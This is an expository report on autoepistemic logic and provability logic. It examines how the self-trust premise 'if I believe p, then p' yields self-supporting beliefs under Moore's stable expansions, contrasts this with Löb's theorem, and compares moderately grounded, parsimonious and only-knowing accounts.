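# Self-supporting beliefs in autoepistemic logic and Löb's theorem

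## The premise "if I believe p, then p" in two logics

Autoepistemic logic, which came out of artificial intelligence in the 1980s, is a formal logic for an agent that reasons about its own beliefs. Provability logic, which came out of the foundations of mathematics in the 1970s, is a formal logic of what a mathematical theory can prove about its own proofs. Both add a single operator to ordinary propositional logic. In autoepistemic logic, Lp means "I believe p" (some authors write K or B instead of L), and in provability logic, □p means "p is provable in this theory". Each language can therefore express a kind of self-trust about one sentence p, either as Lp → p ("if I believe p, then p") or as □p → p ("if p is provable, then p").

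An autoepistemic agent whose only premise is the self-trust premise Lp → p can settle into either of two states of belief. In one, it has no opinion about p. In the other, it believes p, and the only support for the belief is that the agent holds it. In contrast, a theory of arithmetic that proves □p → p also proves p, as the logician Martin Löb showed in the 1950s. This result seems odd at first, because "if p is provable, then p" sounds like something a sound theory should be able to prove for any p.

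### Conclusions that later information can undo

In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion, because a proof of φ from the original premises is still a proof of φ from the larger set. Logicians call a consequence relation with this property *monotonic*. Everyday reasoning is *nonmonotonic*, since new information can remove a conclusion. For example, people who know that the department meets on Wednesdays at noon expect a meeting this Wednesday, but they drop that expectation when they hear that the meeting is cancelled.

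Several logics of the early 1980s tried to capture this, among them two by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle. Robert Moore thought that peculiarities in these two logics showed a confusion about their subject. *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic* (Moore 1983) rebuilt them as a model of an ideally rational agent reasoning about its own beliefs. On this reading, the person expecting the meeting reasons roughly, "If it were off, I would believe that it was off. I have no such belief, so it is on." The conclusion depends on the agent lacking a belief that new information could supply.

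Autoepistemic reasoning goes wrong only where a premise is wrong. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński stress this point in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* and credit it to Moore. "Most birds fly" can be true even if this bird does not fly. But if an agent reasons from "If I do not believe the meeting is off, it is on", does not believe it is off, and the meeting does not take place, then the premise was false. The self-trust premise deserves attention partly because it is the sort of premise about oneself that such an agent might hold.

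### Ideal introspection

The language has letters p, q, r for facts about the world, the usual connectives, and the operator L, which can stand in front of any sentence, including one that already contains L. So Lp, ¬Lp, L¬Lp and Lp → q are all sentences. *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Autoepistemic Logic* (Creignou, Meier and colleagues, 2010) treats Lφ as an atom in deductions, a fresh letter with no inner structure. Cn(X) is the set of all sentences that follow from the set X by propositional logic when Lφ is treated this way. Then Cn({p}) does not contain Lp, and Cn({Lp}) does not contain p. Propositional logic does not even connect Lp with L(p ∧ p). Any link between a sentence and the belief in it has to come from the agent's premises or from conditions on the belief set as a whole.

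Robert Stalnaker supplied such conditions in a paper that circulated from 1980 and that reached print much later, as Stalnaker (1993), *A Note on Non-monotonic Modal Logic*. A set of sentences T is *stable* if it satisfies all three:

1. T = Cn(T): the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs.
2. If φ is in T, then Lφ is in T: the agent believes that it has the beliefs it has.
3. If φ is not in T, then ¬Lφ is in T: the agent believes, of everything it does not believe, that it does not believe it.

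Konolige (1992) explains the idea behind these conditions by dividing the agent's beliefs into two kinds. Beliefs without L are judgments about the world, and they may be false. Beliefs of the form Lφ are about the belief set itself, and an ideal agent makes no mistakes about it. This idealization is severe, because no person can survey the infinite list of things they fail to believe. Moyzes, in *Variants of Stalnaker Stable Belief Sets*, complains of an "extremely perfect" introspective reasoner.

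A consistent stable set contains Lφ only if it contains φ. If φ were missing, the third condition would add ¬Lφ to a set that already contains Lφ, making it inconsistent.

The second, more surprising, is that every stable set T contains Lφ → φ for every sentence φ. The lecture slides *Autoepistemic logic (AEL)* (2002) prove this by cases. If φ is in T, then Lφ → φ follows from φ. If φ is not in T, then ¬Lφ is in T, and Lφ → φ follows from ¬Lφ. So every ideally introspective agent ends up trusting itself about everything. This can be harmless, because the conditionals are a by-product of the agent's beliefs and play no part in settling them. But an agent that starts with Lp → p as a premise can use it to reach p, so the same sentence can then cause trouble.

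Stable sets are infinite and contain nested sentences such as L¬LLp, but they are easy to describe because, as Moore proved, the L-free sentences in a stable set determine all the others. These L-free sentences form the set's *kernel*. In *Stable Theories in Autoepistemic Logic*, Marek showed how to construct the whole set from its kernel, and that every consistent set of L-free sentences closed under consequence is the kernel of exactly one stable set. For a set S of L-free sentences, E(S) is the stable set whose kernel consists of the consequences of S.

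The construction builds E(S) one level of nesting at a time. Level 0 contains the L-free consequences of S. Level n+1 contains everything in level n, Lφ for every φ in level n, and ¬Lφ for every other sentence φ with at most n nested L's. It also contains every sentence with at most n+1 nested L's that follows from these by propositional logic. E(S) is the union of the levels.

E(∅) is the belief set of an agent that knows nothing about the world. Level 0 contains only tautologies. Level 1 adds L(p ∨ ¬p), since the agent believes that tautology, and ¬Lp, ¬L¬p, ¬Lq and so on for everything it has no view about. Level 2 adds L¬Lp and ¬LLp. In E({p}), level 0 also contains p, level 1 contains Lp and ¬Lq, and level 2 contains LLp.

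E({p}) contains more beliefs about the world than E(∅), but it is not a superset of E(∅), because E(∅) includes ¬Lp and E({p}) does not. Marek shows that, in general, no consistent stable set properly contains another. If one kernel has a sentence φ that the other lacks, the first set contains Lφ and the second contains ¬Lφ. An agent that learns φ therefore loses the belief that it does not believe φ. Deciding which of two stable sets has "more" belief therefore requires comparing their kernels.

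### Moore's definition of an expansion

A belief set can be stable without being reasonable. In Konolige's example, an agent's only premise is p ∨ q. One stable set containing that premise also contains p, and an agent with this belief set has perfect insight into its belief in p but no reason to hold it. The conditions so far constrain how beliefs about beliefs relate to beliefs about the world, but not where the beliefs about the world come from.

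Moore's answer was to require that every belief follow from the premises plus accurate information about what the agent believes. For a premise set A, a set T is a *stable expansion* of A if

T = Cn(A ∪ {Lφ : φ ∈ T} ∪ {¬Lφ : φ ∉ T}).

Since T is on both sides, the equation gives a way to test a candidate belief set T but not a way to compute one. The test starts with the premises, adds Lφ for each sentence φ in T and ¬Lφ for each sentence φ not in T, and draws all the propositional consequences. If the result is T again, T is an expansion. Any set that passes is stable. The unfounded set in Konolige's example fails because p does not follow from p ∨ q together with sentences of the form Lφ or ¬Lφ.

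In a passage that Denecker and colleagues quote, Moore explained why he did not build the beliefs up step by step, as in an ordinary proof. That method works if every rule has the form "once these are theorems, add that", because a sentence derived at one stage stays derived at every later stage. But a rule that relies on the absence of a theorem is unsafe at any stage, because that theorem may be derived later. So Moore settled for characterizing the finished belief set by an equation that it must satisfy.

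For example, an agent might have the premises {q, ¬Lp → r}, where q means "today is Wednesday", p means "the meeting is off" and r means "the meeting takes place". The premises depend on the agent's beliefs only through whether p is in T, so there are two cases to try.

Suppose p is not in T. Then ¬Lp is one of the assumptions in the equation, and r follows from it by the second premise. The first premise is q. The remaining assumptions all have the form Lφ or ¬Lφ, and no premise connects them with any L-free formula, so the L-free consequences are exactly those of q and r. These do not include p, which agrees with the supposition, so the expansion is E({q, r}).

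Now suppose p is in T. The equation then supplies Lp, so the second premise has no effect, and the only fact about the world that remains is q. Since p does not follow from q, p is on the left side of the equation but not the right, and this case gives no expansion.

The agent therefore has exactly one expansion, in which the meeting takes place. If p is added to the premises, the belief set contains Lp and not ¬Lp, and the only expansion is E({p, q}), which does not contain r. The operator Cn is monotonic throughout. Marek and Truszczyński point out in *Modal logic for default reasoning* that the nonmonotonic behavior arises because T helps to determine its own assumptions.

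Gelfond (1987), in *On Stratified Autoepistemic Theories*, recalls two of Moore's examples. The premise ¬Lp → p has no consistent expansion, and the pair {¬Lp → q, ¬Lq → p} has two, one with q and one with p. But a consistent set S of premises without L has exactly one expansion, E(S).

Konolige also gives an example of why someone might want the self-trust premise. Let p be "the copier repairman has arrived" and q be "the copier is OK". The agent believes ¬q (the copier is broken) and ¬Lp → q (if I do not believe the repairman has arrived, then the copier is OK). These two premises imply Lp, so the agent can deduce that it believes the repairman has arrived, but it cannot derive that he *has* arrived. No belief set passes Moore's test. If Lp → p is added as a premise, there is an expansion, and it contains p.

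This is rather poor reasoning about copiers, and Konolige concedes that a designer might not want it. But the example does show that Lp → p has content as a premise. Konolige calls it a nonlogical axiom. It asserts a connection between the agent's beliefs and the world that may or may not hold.

Moore's equation includes the set {Lφ : φ ∈ T}, which lets the agent assume its positive beliefs. McDermott and Doyle's earlier scheme let it assume only sentences of the form ¬Lφ. Under Moore's equation, an agent with the premise Lp → p may therefore assume Lp and derive p, which confirms the assumption. In this report, a belief is *self-supporting* if an expansion contains it only because the agent assumed that it held that belief.

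### Provability inside arithmetic

The operator □, by contrast, is defined in the language of Peano arithmetic, or PA, a standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. The sentences of PA are about addition, multiplication and the like, and do not mention sentences or proofs. Kurt Gödel got around this by assigning every formula and every proof a code number. The relation "y is the code of a correct proof of the formula with code x" then becomes a relation between numbers, which a formula Proof(y, x) can express. The formula "there is a y such that Proof(y, x)" expresses provability, and □p abbreviates the result of putting the code of p in place of x.

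So □p is a claim about numbers that is true or false regardless of what anyone assumes. Lp, by contrast, is an atom, and only the conditions on T connect it to p.

Löb isolated three facts about □ that suffice for a great deal of reasoning about provability. They are known as the *derivability conditions*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes them as a useful reworking of more complicated ones that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published in 1939. For all sentences A and B:

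1. If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
2. PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. PA proves □A → □□A.

The first condition holds because a proof is a finite object and PA can check any particular finite calculation, including the one that verifies a given proof. The second holds because a proof of A → B and a proof of A can be combined into a proof of B. The third is the first condition stated as a theorem of PA itself.

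The first condition is a rule, *necessitation*, that applies only once there is a proof of A. It does not provide the conditional A → □A, which would mean that if A is true then A is provable.

Necessitation resembles Stalnaker's second condition, which passes from φ to Lφ. His third condition has no analogue here, because if PA is consistent, it never proves that a sentence is unprovable, even when it is unprovable.

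Provability logic studies □ without the arithmetic underneath. Its central system is called GL, for Gödel and Löb. The axioms of GL are all propositional tautologies, the distribution axiom □(A → B) → (□A → □B), and the Löb axiom

□(□A → A) → □A.

The rules are modus ponens and necessitation. The third derivability condition, □A → □□A, is not listed because GL can derive it. Let C stand for A ∧ □A. By distribution, □C implies □A, so A implies □C → C. Necessitation and distribution turn this into □A → □(□C → C), and the Löb axiom then gives □A → □C. Since C includes □A, □C implies □□A, and therefore □A implies □□A.

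Researchers in several countries showed in the 1970s that GL captures exactly what PA can prove, in propositional terms, about its own provability. The Löb axiom had first appeared in print in 1963, in a paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics. The schema □A → A is not an axiom of GL, and adding it would make GL inconsistent. Necessitation would turn the instance □⊥ → ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, into □(□⊥ → ⊥). The Löb axiom would then yield □⊥, and ⊥ would follow from □⊥ and the original instance.

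Löb's theorem is the fact about PA that lies behind the axiom:

If PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p.

Löb found the theorem while answering Leon Henkin's 1952 question about sentences that assert their own provability. Everything that PA proves is true of the natural numbers, so □p → p is true for every p. By the theorem, however, PA can prove □p → p only when it already proves p. For example, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that if 0 = 1 is provable in PA, then 0 = 1. This limit applies only when □ means provability in the same theory that does the proving. Set theory, which is much stronger than PA, proves □p → p for every p when □ means provability in PA.

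## Why the premise has two stable expansions

The premise Lp → p has exactly two expansions, E(∅) and E({p}). Moore's equation is enough to show this. A second calculation, using possible worlds, makes it easier to see why the other candidates fail.

### Testing the candidates

For this premise, Moore's equation is

T = Cn({Lp → p} ∪ {Lφ : φ ∈ T} ∪ {¬Lφ : φ ∉ T}).

The only fact about the agent's beliefs that affects the premise is whether p is in T, so there are two cases, as there were for the department meeting.

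Suppose p is not in T. Then ¬Lp is one of the assumptions. The premise follows from ¬Lp, so it adds nothing, and the other assumptions concern only what is believed. The L-free consequences are therefore just the tautologies. These do not include p, which agrees with the supposition, so T = E(∅).

Now suppose p is in T. Then Lp is one of the assumptions, and p follows from Lp and Lp → p. The L-free consequences are exactly those of p, which again agrees with the supposition, so T = E({p}).

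Niemelä and Rintanen, in *On the Impact of Stratification on the Complexity of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, describe a general version of this shortcut, which Niemelä proved correct in 1990. A choice contains either Lφ or ¬Lφ for each sentence of the form Lφ that occurs in the premises. It is *full* if, together with the premises, it entails φ whenever it contains Lφ and does not entail φ whenever it contains ¬Lφ. Full choices correspond one to one with stable expansions, so premises that contain n sentences of the form Lφ have at most 2ⁿ expansions. For Lp → p, the possible choices are {Lp} and {¬Lp}, and both are full.

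### Four belief states

A *possible world* is an assignment of truth values to the atoms, and a *belief state* is the set of worlds that the agent regards as possible. The agent believes φ if φ is true in all of them. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, reports that every stable set corresponds to a set of worlds in this way. If p is the only atom, there are two worlds and hence four belief states:

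- If both worlds are possible, the agent has no opinion about p.
- If only the world with p is possible, the agent believes p.
- If only the world with ¬p is possible, the agent believes ¬p.
- If no world is possible, the agent believes everything, contradictions included, because any sentence is trivially true in all of no worlds.

Denecker and colleagues express Moore's test as an operator D on belief states. D(B) is the set of all worlds in which the premises are true when B determines which sentences Lφ are true. An expansion is a belief state B with D(B) = B.

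If the agent has no opinion about p, Lp is false, so Lp → p is true in both worlds and D returns both. If the agent believes p, Lp is true, so the premise is true only in the world with p, and D returns that world. In each case D returns the belief state it started from, so each state gives a stable expansion.

D changes the other two belief states. If the agent believes ¬p, Lp is false, so the premise is true in both worlds and gives no support to ¬p. D therefore returns the state of no opinion. If the agent believes everything, Lp is true, so D returns only the world with p, and the agent's beliefs are no longer contradictory.

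So this agent can hold p, but not ¬p, as a self-supporting belief, because it has the self-trust premise only for p. If it adopts Lφ → φ for every sentence φ, then D(B) = B for all four states, including the contradictory one, because any world outside B makes some believed sentence false and so violates a premise. Moore likewise concludes that "an agent who assumes that he is infallible" can end up believing anything.

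### How the assumption confirms itself

Moore's equation lets the agent assume Lφ as freely as ¬Lφ. The assumption ¬Lφ is correct if the agent never derives φ, so a candidate expansion fails if the agent uses ¬Lφ to derive φ. The assumption Lφ is correct if the agent does derive φ, and the equation allows the agent to use Lφ in that derivation. With the premise Lp → p, the agent can assume Lp and derive p in one step. Because the equation permits such self-supporting beliefs, Marek and Truszczyński describe Moore's expansions as weakly grounded.

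An obvious repair is to delete {Lφ : φ ∈ T} from the equation, which restores McDermott and Doyle's original definition. This removes the self-supporting belief because, if p is in T, the assumptions now include neither Lp nor ¬Lp, and p does not follow from Lp → p without Lp.

But Moore had a reason for including the positive assumptions. Without them, the agent may have no insight into what it believes, although it still has perfect insight into what it does not believe. For example, the premises {p, ¬Lp} have a consistent solution under the older definition, in which the agent believes both p and that it does not believe p. Removing self-support while preserving this kind of introspection therefore requires more than deleting the positive assumptions.

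Other principles about belief have no effect as premises. Moore proved that adding a premise doesn't change whether T passes his test if the premise is true in every world where the sentences Lφ have the truth values T gives them. For a stable T, Lφ → LLφ ("if I believe φ, I believe that I believe it") and ¬Lφ → L¬Lφ meet this condition. Lp → p also meets it when T is E(∅), since Lp is then false. When T is E({p}), however, Lp is true and p could still be false. Lp → p is then a substantive claim about the world, and adding it to the empty premise set makes E({p}) an expansion, which it was not before.

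### Two meanings of "grounded"

Moore called all his expansions grounded, including E({p}). He defined T as *grounded* in the premises A if the right-hand side of his equation contains every sentence in T, and p meets this condition.

Moore justified the word "grounded" by proving that T is grounded in A if and only if it is *sound* with respect to A. This means that all the agent's beliefs are true in any world where its premises are true, with Lφ counting as true exactly when φ is in T. In E({p}) the agent believes p, so Lp is true. If the premise Lp → p is also true, then p must be true.

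Thomas and Vollmer (2010), in *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics*, suggest calling the same expansion ungrounded because no iterative construction reaches it. In this sense, a belief in T is *ungrounded* if the agent cannot derive it from the premises step by step. At any step, the agent may use ¬Lφ for any φ outside T, but it may use Lφ only after it has derived φ. To derive p from Lp → p, the agent needs Lp, which it cannot use until it has derived p, so it can never derive p.

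The two usages are compatible, and Moore was aware of the circularity. He observed that in his logic an agent can acquire a belief and then justify it with the premise that if it believes p, then p is true. In McDermott's 1982 logics the agent has to justify a belief before acquiring it, which Moore thought made L closer to "justified belief" than to belief.

Soundness is also a weaker guarantee for this premise than it appears. Suppose p is false. While the agent has no opinion about p, Lp is false, so the premise Lp → p is true and the agent has made no mistake. If it then moves to E({p}), Lp becomes true and the premise becomes false. Moore compares L to words such as "I" and "now", whose reference depends on the context, and here the context is the agent's whole set of beliefs. So an agent that found Lp → p true while it had no opinion about p has learned nothing about whether p would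 be true if it believed p. Moore's theorem still holds, but it guarantees soundness only when the premise is true, and adopting the belief can make the premise false.

### Similar premises with different results

Several short premises resemble Lp → p. The table shows what D returns from each of the four belief states, where "none" means no opinion and "all" means the contradictory state.

| Premises | From none | From p | From ¬p | From all | Expansions |
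|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lp → p | none | p | none | p | E(∅) and E({p}) |
| p | p | p | p | p | E({p}) |
| ¬Lp → p | p | none | p | none | no expansion |
| Lp | all | none | all | none | no expansion |
| p → Lp | ¬p | none | ¬p | none | E({¬p}) |
| Lp ↔ p | ¬p | p | ¬p | p | E({p}) and E({¬p}) |

With p itself as the premise, D returns p from every starting state. The resulting set E({p}) contains exactly the same sentences as the set that the self-trust premise permits. Determining whether an agent's belief in p supports itself therefore requires knowing the agent's premises as well as its beliefs.

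The premise ¬Lp → p ("if I do not believe p, then p") has no stable expansion. An agent that does not believe p has a reason to believe it, but loses that reason once it does. Adding Lp → p, which has two expansions on its own, gives the set {Lp → p, ¬Lp → p}. This set is equivalent to p in propositional logic, because either Lp or ¬Lp must hold, so its only expansion is E({p}).

The premise Lp has no expansion on its own. If p is in T, it has no support, since Lp does not entail p. If p is not in T, the assumption ¬Lp contradicts the premise, so everything follows, including p. Denecker and colleagues are not sure that this verdict is right for an agent as opposed to a system of proofs. They see no obvious reason why an agent could not believe only p and its consequences, and they point out that Halpern and Moses's logic of minimal knowledge allows this state for the premise Lp. Under Moore's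 equation, adding self-trust lets the agent derive p, so {Lp, Lp → p} has exactly one expansion, E({p}). The copier example in the previous section worked the same way, except that the agent had to deduce Lp from its other premises.

The converse premise, p → Lp, supports a much more reasonable inference. Moore, for example, believes that he has no older brother, though nobody told him so. He believes that he would know if he had one, and he knows of none. Here the agent infers ¬p from not believing p, and the only expansion is E({¬p}).

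### Loops through several beliefs

Self-support does not require a premise of the form Lφ → φ. Consider {La → b, Lb → a}. If T contains neither a nor b, neither premise applies and T is E(∅). If T contains a but not b, then La is an assumption and b follows, so T is not an expansion. T cannot contain b but not a, for the same reason. If T contains both, La yields b and Lb yields a, so T is E({a, b}). There are again two expansions, and in E({a, b}) each belief's only support is the other.

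Longer loops work in the same way, so it is not enough to check whether any single premise leads from a belief to its own content. Niemelä and Rintanen use a test due to Marek and Truszczyński that catches loops of any length. It applies to finite sets of premises in which conditions about belief, possibly together with an L-free condition, imply an L-free conclusion. An arrow runs from each atom in a conclusion to each atom anywhere in the same premise, and is marked if the target atom occurs under L. If no marked arrow lies on a closed path, and all the conclusions can be true together, the set is *stratified* and has exactly one stable expansion. Lp → p gives a marked arrow from p to itself, and the pair above gives marked arrows from b to a and from a to b.

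A closed path with a marked arrow does not guarantee a second expansion. The set {p, ¬Lp → p} has such a path but only one expansion, because p is a premise and so belongs to every expansion.

A theory can have two expansions without either relying on a self-supporting belief. In the expansion of Moore's pair {¬La → b, ¬Lb → a} that contains a, the agent believes a because it does not believe b. The assumption ¬Lb is correct because nothing in that expansion yields b, so a can be derived without starting from La. Both expansions are grounded by the derivation-order standard.

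### When the expansions disagree

If a premise set has several expansions, *credulous* reasoning accepts a sentence that is in at least one of them, while *sceptical* reasoning accepts only sentences that are in all of them. Credulous reasoning from Lp → p accepts p. Sceptical reasoning does not, and the only sentences about the world it accepts are tautologies.

Moore took these questions to arise from two points of view, the agent's and an outside observer's. The agent's beliefs form one expansion or another, so from its point of view there are alternative sets of theorems. An observer who knows only the agent's premises, and that the agent is ideally rational, can be sure only of the beliefs that all the expansions share. When the premise is Lp → p, the observer cannot tell whether the agent believes p.

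The agent cannot adopt the observer's answer, the intersection of E(∅) and E({p}), as its own set of beliefs, because the intersection contains neither p nor ¬Lp and so violates Stalnaker's third condition. It could, however, keep only the L-free beliefs common to both expansions and then introspect on those. For this premise, that more cautious method yields E(∅), which is itself an expansion.

This stops working if the agent has one more premise. Niemelä and Rintanen work through {Lp → p, ¬Lp → q}. If the agent believes p, the second premise has no effect and the expansion is E({p}). If it does not believe p, it derives q and the expansion is E({q}). So whether the agent believes q depends on whether it has a self-supporting belief about a different subject. An observer can conclude that p ∨ q is true if the premises are, and that the agent believes either p or q. But the more cautious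 E({p ∨ q}) is not an expansion. It contains ¬Lp, which together with ¬Lp → q would yield q, and it lacks q. The agent therefore has to adopt one of the two expansions. Neither credulous nor sceptical reasoning selects E({q}) on the ground that q has independent support, because both depend only on which expansions contain a sentence. For Lp → p alone, a preference for the smallest kernel would at least rule out E({p}).

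When a premise has no expansion, as with ¬Lp → p, sceptical reasoning accepts every sentence, because each is vacuously in all expansions, and credulous reasoning accepts none. Denecker and colleagues are also suspicious of multiple expansions. They think an agent with incomplete knowledge has one belief state containing several possible worlds, whereas several belief states would describe an agent that does not know what to believe.

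Both kinds of reasoning are also computationally hard. According to Thomas and Vollmer, credulous reasoning is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ and sceptical reasoning for Π₂ᵖ, which lie one level above NP and coNP. The hardness proof encodes the question of whether some truth values for x₁, …, xₙ make a formula ψ true whatever the values of y₁, …, yₘ. The corresponding premises are Lxᵢ ↔ xᵢ for each i, together with Lψ. Each biconditional lets the agent believe either xᵢ, supported only by that belief itself, or ¬xᵢ. The self-supporting beliefs thus serve as guesses at the values of x₁, …, xₙ, and the premise Lψ eliminates every combination of choices that does not entail ψ. An expansion exists exactly when the answer to the original question is yes.

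### Only knowing

Moore's condition that the agent believes nothing beyond what its premises support applies to whole sets of sentences and is stated outside the language. In *All I Know*, Levesque expressed it inside the language by adding an operator O to a logic of belief, where Oα means that the agent believes only α. Oα is true in a belief state B if B contains exactly the worlds in which α is true, where B itself determines which sentences Lφ are true. So α must be true in every world in B, which means that the agent believes α. B must also contain every world in which α is true, which means that the agent has not excluded any world without a reason from α. Together these requirements are equivalent to D(B) = B, so the belief states in which Oα is true are Moore's expansions of {α}.

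For the self-trust premise, only the second requirement rules out any belief states. L(Lp → p) is true in all four, because every ideally introspective agent trusts itself about p, but O(Lp → p) is true in only two. An agent that believes ¬p also believes Lp → p, but it fails the second requirement because it excludes the world where p is true, and Lp → p is true in that world too.

If ⊤ is a tautology, the result is an equivalence that holds in every belief state, however many atoms there are:

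O(Lp → p) ↔ (O⊤ ∨ Op).

Only knowing Lp → p, written O(Lp → p), is equivalent to O⊤ ∨ Op. If the agent does not believe p, the premise is true in all worlds, so the agent considers them all possible and O⊤ holds. If the agent believes p, the premise is true in exactly the worlds where p is true, so Op holds. The converse follows by reversing these steps. Similarly, only knowing (Lp → p) ∧ (¬Lp → q) is equivalent to Op ∨ Oq.

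Op determines everything the agent believes, but O(Lp → p) does not, because it implies neither Lp nor ¬Lp. It does imply ¬L¬p, and ¬Lq for any other atom q. The slides *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing* summarise Levesque's general result that a belief follows from only knowing some premises exactly when it is in every autoepistemic expansion of those premises. Sceptical reasoning thus becomes ordinary logical implication from a sentence that begins with O. The premises ¬Lp → p and Lp have no expansions, so O(¬Lp → p) and OLp are false in every belief state, and neither premise can be all that an agent knows.

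## Moderately grounded expansions: believing no more than necessary

A natural way to exclude the self-supporting belief in p is to require the agent to believe as little about the world as its premises allow. Konolige (1988) introduced this requirement in *On The Relation Between Default and Autoepistemic Logic* while looking for the expansions that correspond to Reiter's default logic, a formalism for rules that apply unless something blocks them. An expansion of a premise set A is *moderately grounded* if no stable set containing A has a kernel that is a proper subset of the expansion's kernel.

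Moderate groundedness gives the intuitive answer for Lp → p. Every stable set contains Lp → p, so E(∅) does, and E(∅) has the smallest kernel of any stable set. Since E(∅) is also an expansion, it is moderately grounded. E({p}) is not, because E(∅) contains the premise and has a smaller kernel. The test also excludes the circular expansion of {La → b, Lb → a} without tracing the loop, since both premises belong to E(∅). An agent whose premises are Lφ → φ for every sentence φ can hold any stable set under Moore's definition, but its only moderately grounded expansion is E(∅).

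### Which rivals count

*Reasoning with Parsimonious and Moderately Grounded Expansions* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1992) also studies a weaker requirement. An expansion is *parsimonious* if no other expansion of the same premises has a smaller kernel. This comparison leaves out stable sets that are not expansions. Every moderately grounded expansion is parsimonious, and for Lp → p the two requirements select the same expansions.

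They differ on {Lp → p, p → q, Lq}. The premise Lq means that the agent believes q, but q does not follow from it. Any expansion must contain q, since otherwise it would contain ¬Lq, which contradicts the premise. The agent can derive q only from p, and p only from Lp. The set therefore has one expansion, E({p, q}), in which p supports itself and q follows from p.

E({p, q}) is parsimonious because it is the only expansion. But the stable set E({q}) also contains all three premises. It contains Lq because it contains q, p → q because q entails it, and Lp → p because every stable set contains it. Its kernel is smaller than that of E({p, q}), so E({p, q}) is not moderately grounded, and the agent has no moderately grounded expansion.

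Yuan gives a similar case without a bare premise like Lq in *Autoepistemic Logic of First Order and Its Expressive Power*. With the atoms renamed, the premises are {Lp → p, p → q, ¬Lq → p}. An agent that did not believe q would have to conclude p and then q, so it must believe q. As before, the agent can derive q only through its self-supporting belief in p, and E({q}) contains the premises and has a smaller kernel.

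In both examples the agent needs a reason for q, and p is the only one it can get. Parsimony lets the agent keep p, but moderate groundedness rejects it, even though the smaller set E({q}) doesn't help the agent either, because nothing in it supports q. If the aim is to exclude self-support, rejecting p seems right, but moderate groundedness can leave an agent without an acceptable belief set even when its premises have an expansion. Parsimony never does this when the premise set is finite, because there are then finitely many expansions, so at least one of them is minimal.

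Eiter and Gottlob observe that, for finite premise sets, an L-free sentence belongs to all parsimonious expansions if and only if it belongs to all expansions. This is because, if some expansion lacks the sentence, so does any parsimonious expansion with a smaller kernel. A sceptical reasoner that switches to parsimonious expansions therefore gains no beliefs about the world. From Lp → p, for example, it gains only beliefs about itself, such as ¬Lp.

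### Assuming only ignorance

There is another way to describe the same expansions, in terms of the reasoning that produces them. Moore's equation lets the agent assume Lφ for whatever it believes. The alternative lets it assume only ignorance about the world, and replaces the positive assumptions with rules of introspection:

T = Cn_K45(A ∪ {¬Lφ : φ is L-free and φ ∉ T}).

Here Cn_K45 is consequence in the modal logic K45, which adds necessitation and three axioms to propositional logic:

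- K: L(φ → ψ) → (Lφ → Lψ)
- 4: Lφ → LLφ
- 5: ¬Lφ → L¬Lφ

The solutions of this equation are the expansions that are minimal among all stable sets containing A. Marek and Truszczyński credit Konolige's 1988 paper with the proof that minimality and moderate groundedness coincide.

The formula φ must be L-free. Otherwise the agent could assume ¬L¬Lp, because E({p}) does not contain ¬Lp. By axiom 5, an agent that did not believe p would believe ¬Lp, so the agent could deduce Lp from ¬L¬Lp, and then p. This would bring back the positive assumption indirectly. As Konolige notes, the larger set of assumptions turns K45 back into Moore's logic.

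One half of the equivalence has a short proof. Let T be a solution, and suppose some stable set U contains A and has a kernel that is a proper subset of T's. U lacks every L-free sentence that T lacks, so U contains all the assumptions ¬Lφ used to derive T. Stable sets are closed under the rules of K45, so U also contains everything that follows from A and these assumptions. That includes the kernel of T, so U's kernel cannot be a proper subset of T's.

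The other half depends on T being an expansion. Suppose T is an expansion and no stable set containing A has a smaller kernel, but some φ in T's kernel does not follow in K45 from A and the assumptions. Then there are a belief state B and a world w such that, when B determines which sentences Lψ are true, the premises and assumptions are true in w and in every world of B, but φ is false in w. The stable set that corresponds to B contains A and has no L-free beliefs that T lacks, so by minimality it is T. Since T is an expansion, its belief state B includes every world where the premises are true, including w. But φ is in T, so it is true in every world of B, which contradicts its being false in w.

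Konolige argued in 1992 that moderate groundedness is the best standard for an ideal agent with perfect awareness of its beliefs. Such an agent should assume as little as possible about what it believes, and he takes the minimum to be ignorance about L-free sentences. It should deduce everything else, and may use any sound principle of introspection to do so. The weakest rules that guarantee a stable belief set are propositional logic, necessitation and a rule for deriving nested sentences of the form ¬Lφ. The strongest system he accepts is K45, which gives the moderately grounded expansions.

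He leaves out the schema Lφ → φ because a belief about the world can be false. Every stable set contains the schema, so stability alone would not justify leaving it out. His argument therefore relies on the judgment that an agent may take facts about its own mind for granted, but not its own reliability.

### How self-support survives

Minimality measures how much an agent believes about the world. It does not track how the agent came to believe it. Marek and Truszczyński show the consequence with {¬Lp → q, Lp → p}, whose expansions are E({p}) and E({q}). A stable set that lacks p contains ¬Lp, so if it contains the premises it also contains q. Every stable set containing these premises therefore contains p or q. The smallest possible kernels are the consequences of p and the consequences of q, and neither includes the other. Both expansions are moderately grounded, although p supports itself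 and q does not. (Only E({q}) is an iterative expansion, a notion that takes the order of derivation into account.)

The premise ¬Lp → q alone has just one expansion, E({q}), because nothing supports p. So by trusting itself about p, the agent loses the default conclusion q, and requiring minimality does not restore it.

The K45 equation shows how the agent can reach p without assuming Lp. Suppose that its belief set is E({p}):

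1. The agent does not believe q, so it may assume ¬Lq.
2. The agent believes ¬Lp → q, so if it believed ¬Lp it would also believe q. Hence ¬L¬Lp.
3. By axiom 5, if the agent did not believe p, it would believe ¬Lp. Hence Lp.
4. From Lp and Lp → p, the agent concludes p.

Each step is good introspection, but the agent lacks the belief in q only because it believes p. If it didn't believe p, it would have derived q from ¬Lp → q. The reasoning is therefore still circular, now by way of q.

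This example also counts against Konolige's view that there is no practical difference between the weakest and the strongest of his systems. He thought they disagreed only about premise sets that include something like ¬Lp → p, which people would be unlikely to write on purpose. But they also disagree about {¬Lp → q, Lp → p}, which contains no such premise. Step 3 needs axiom 5, and under the weakest rules the agent can never derive p, so E({p}) is not a solution.

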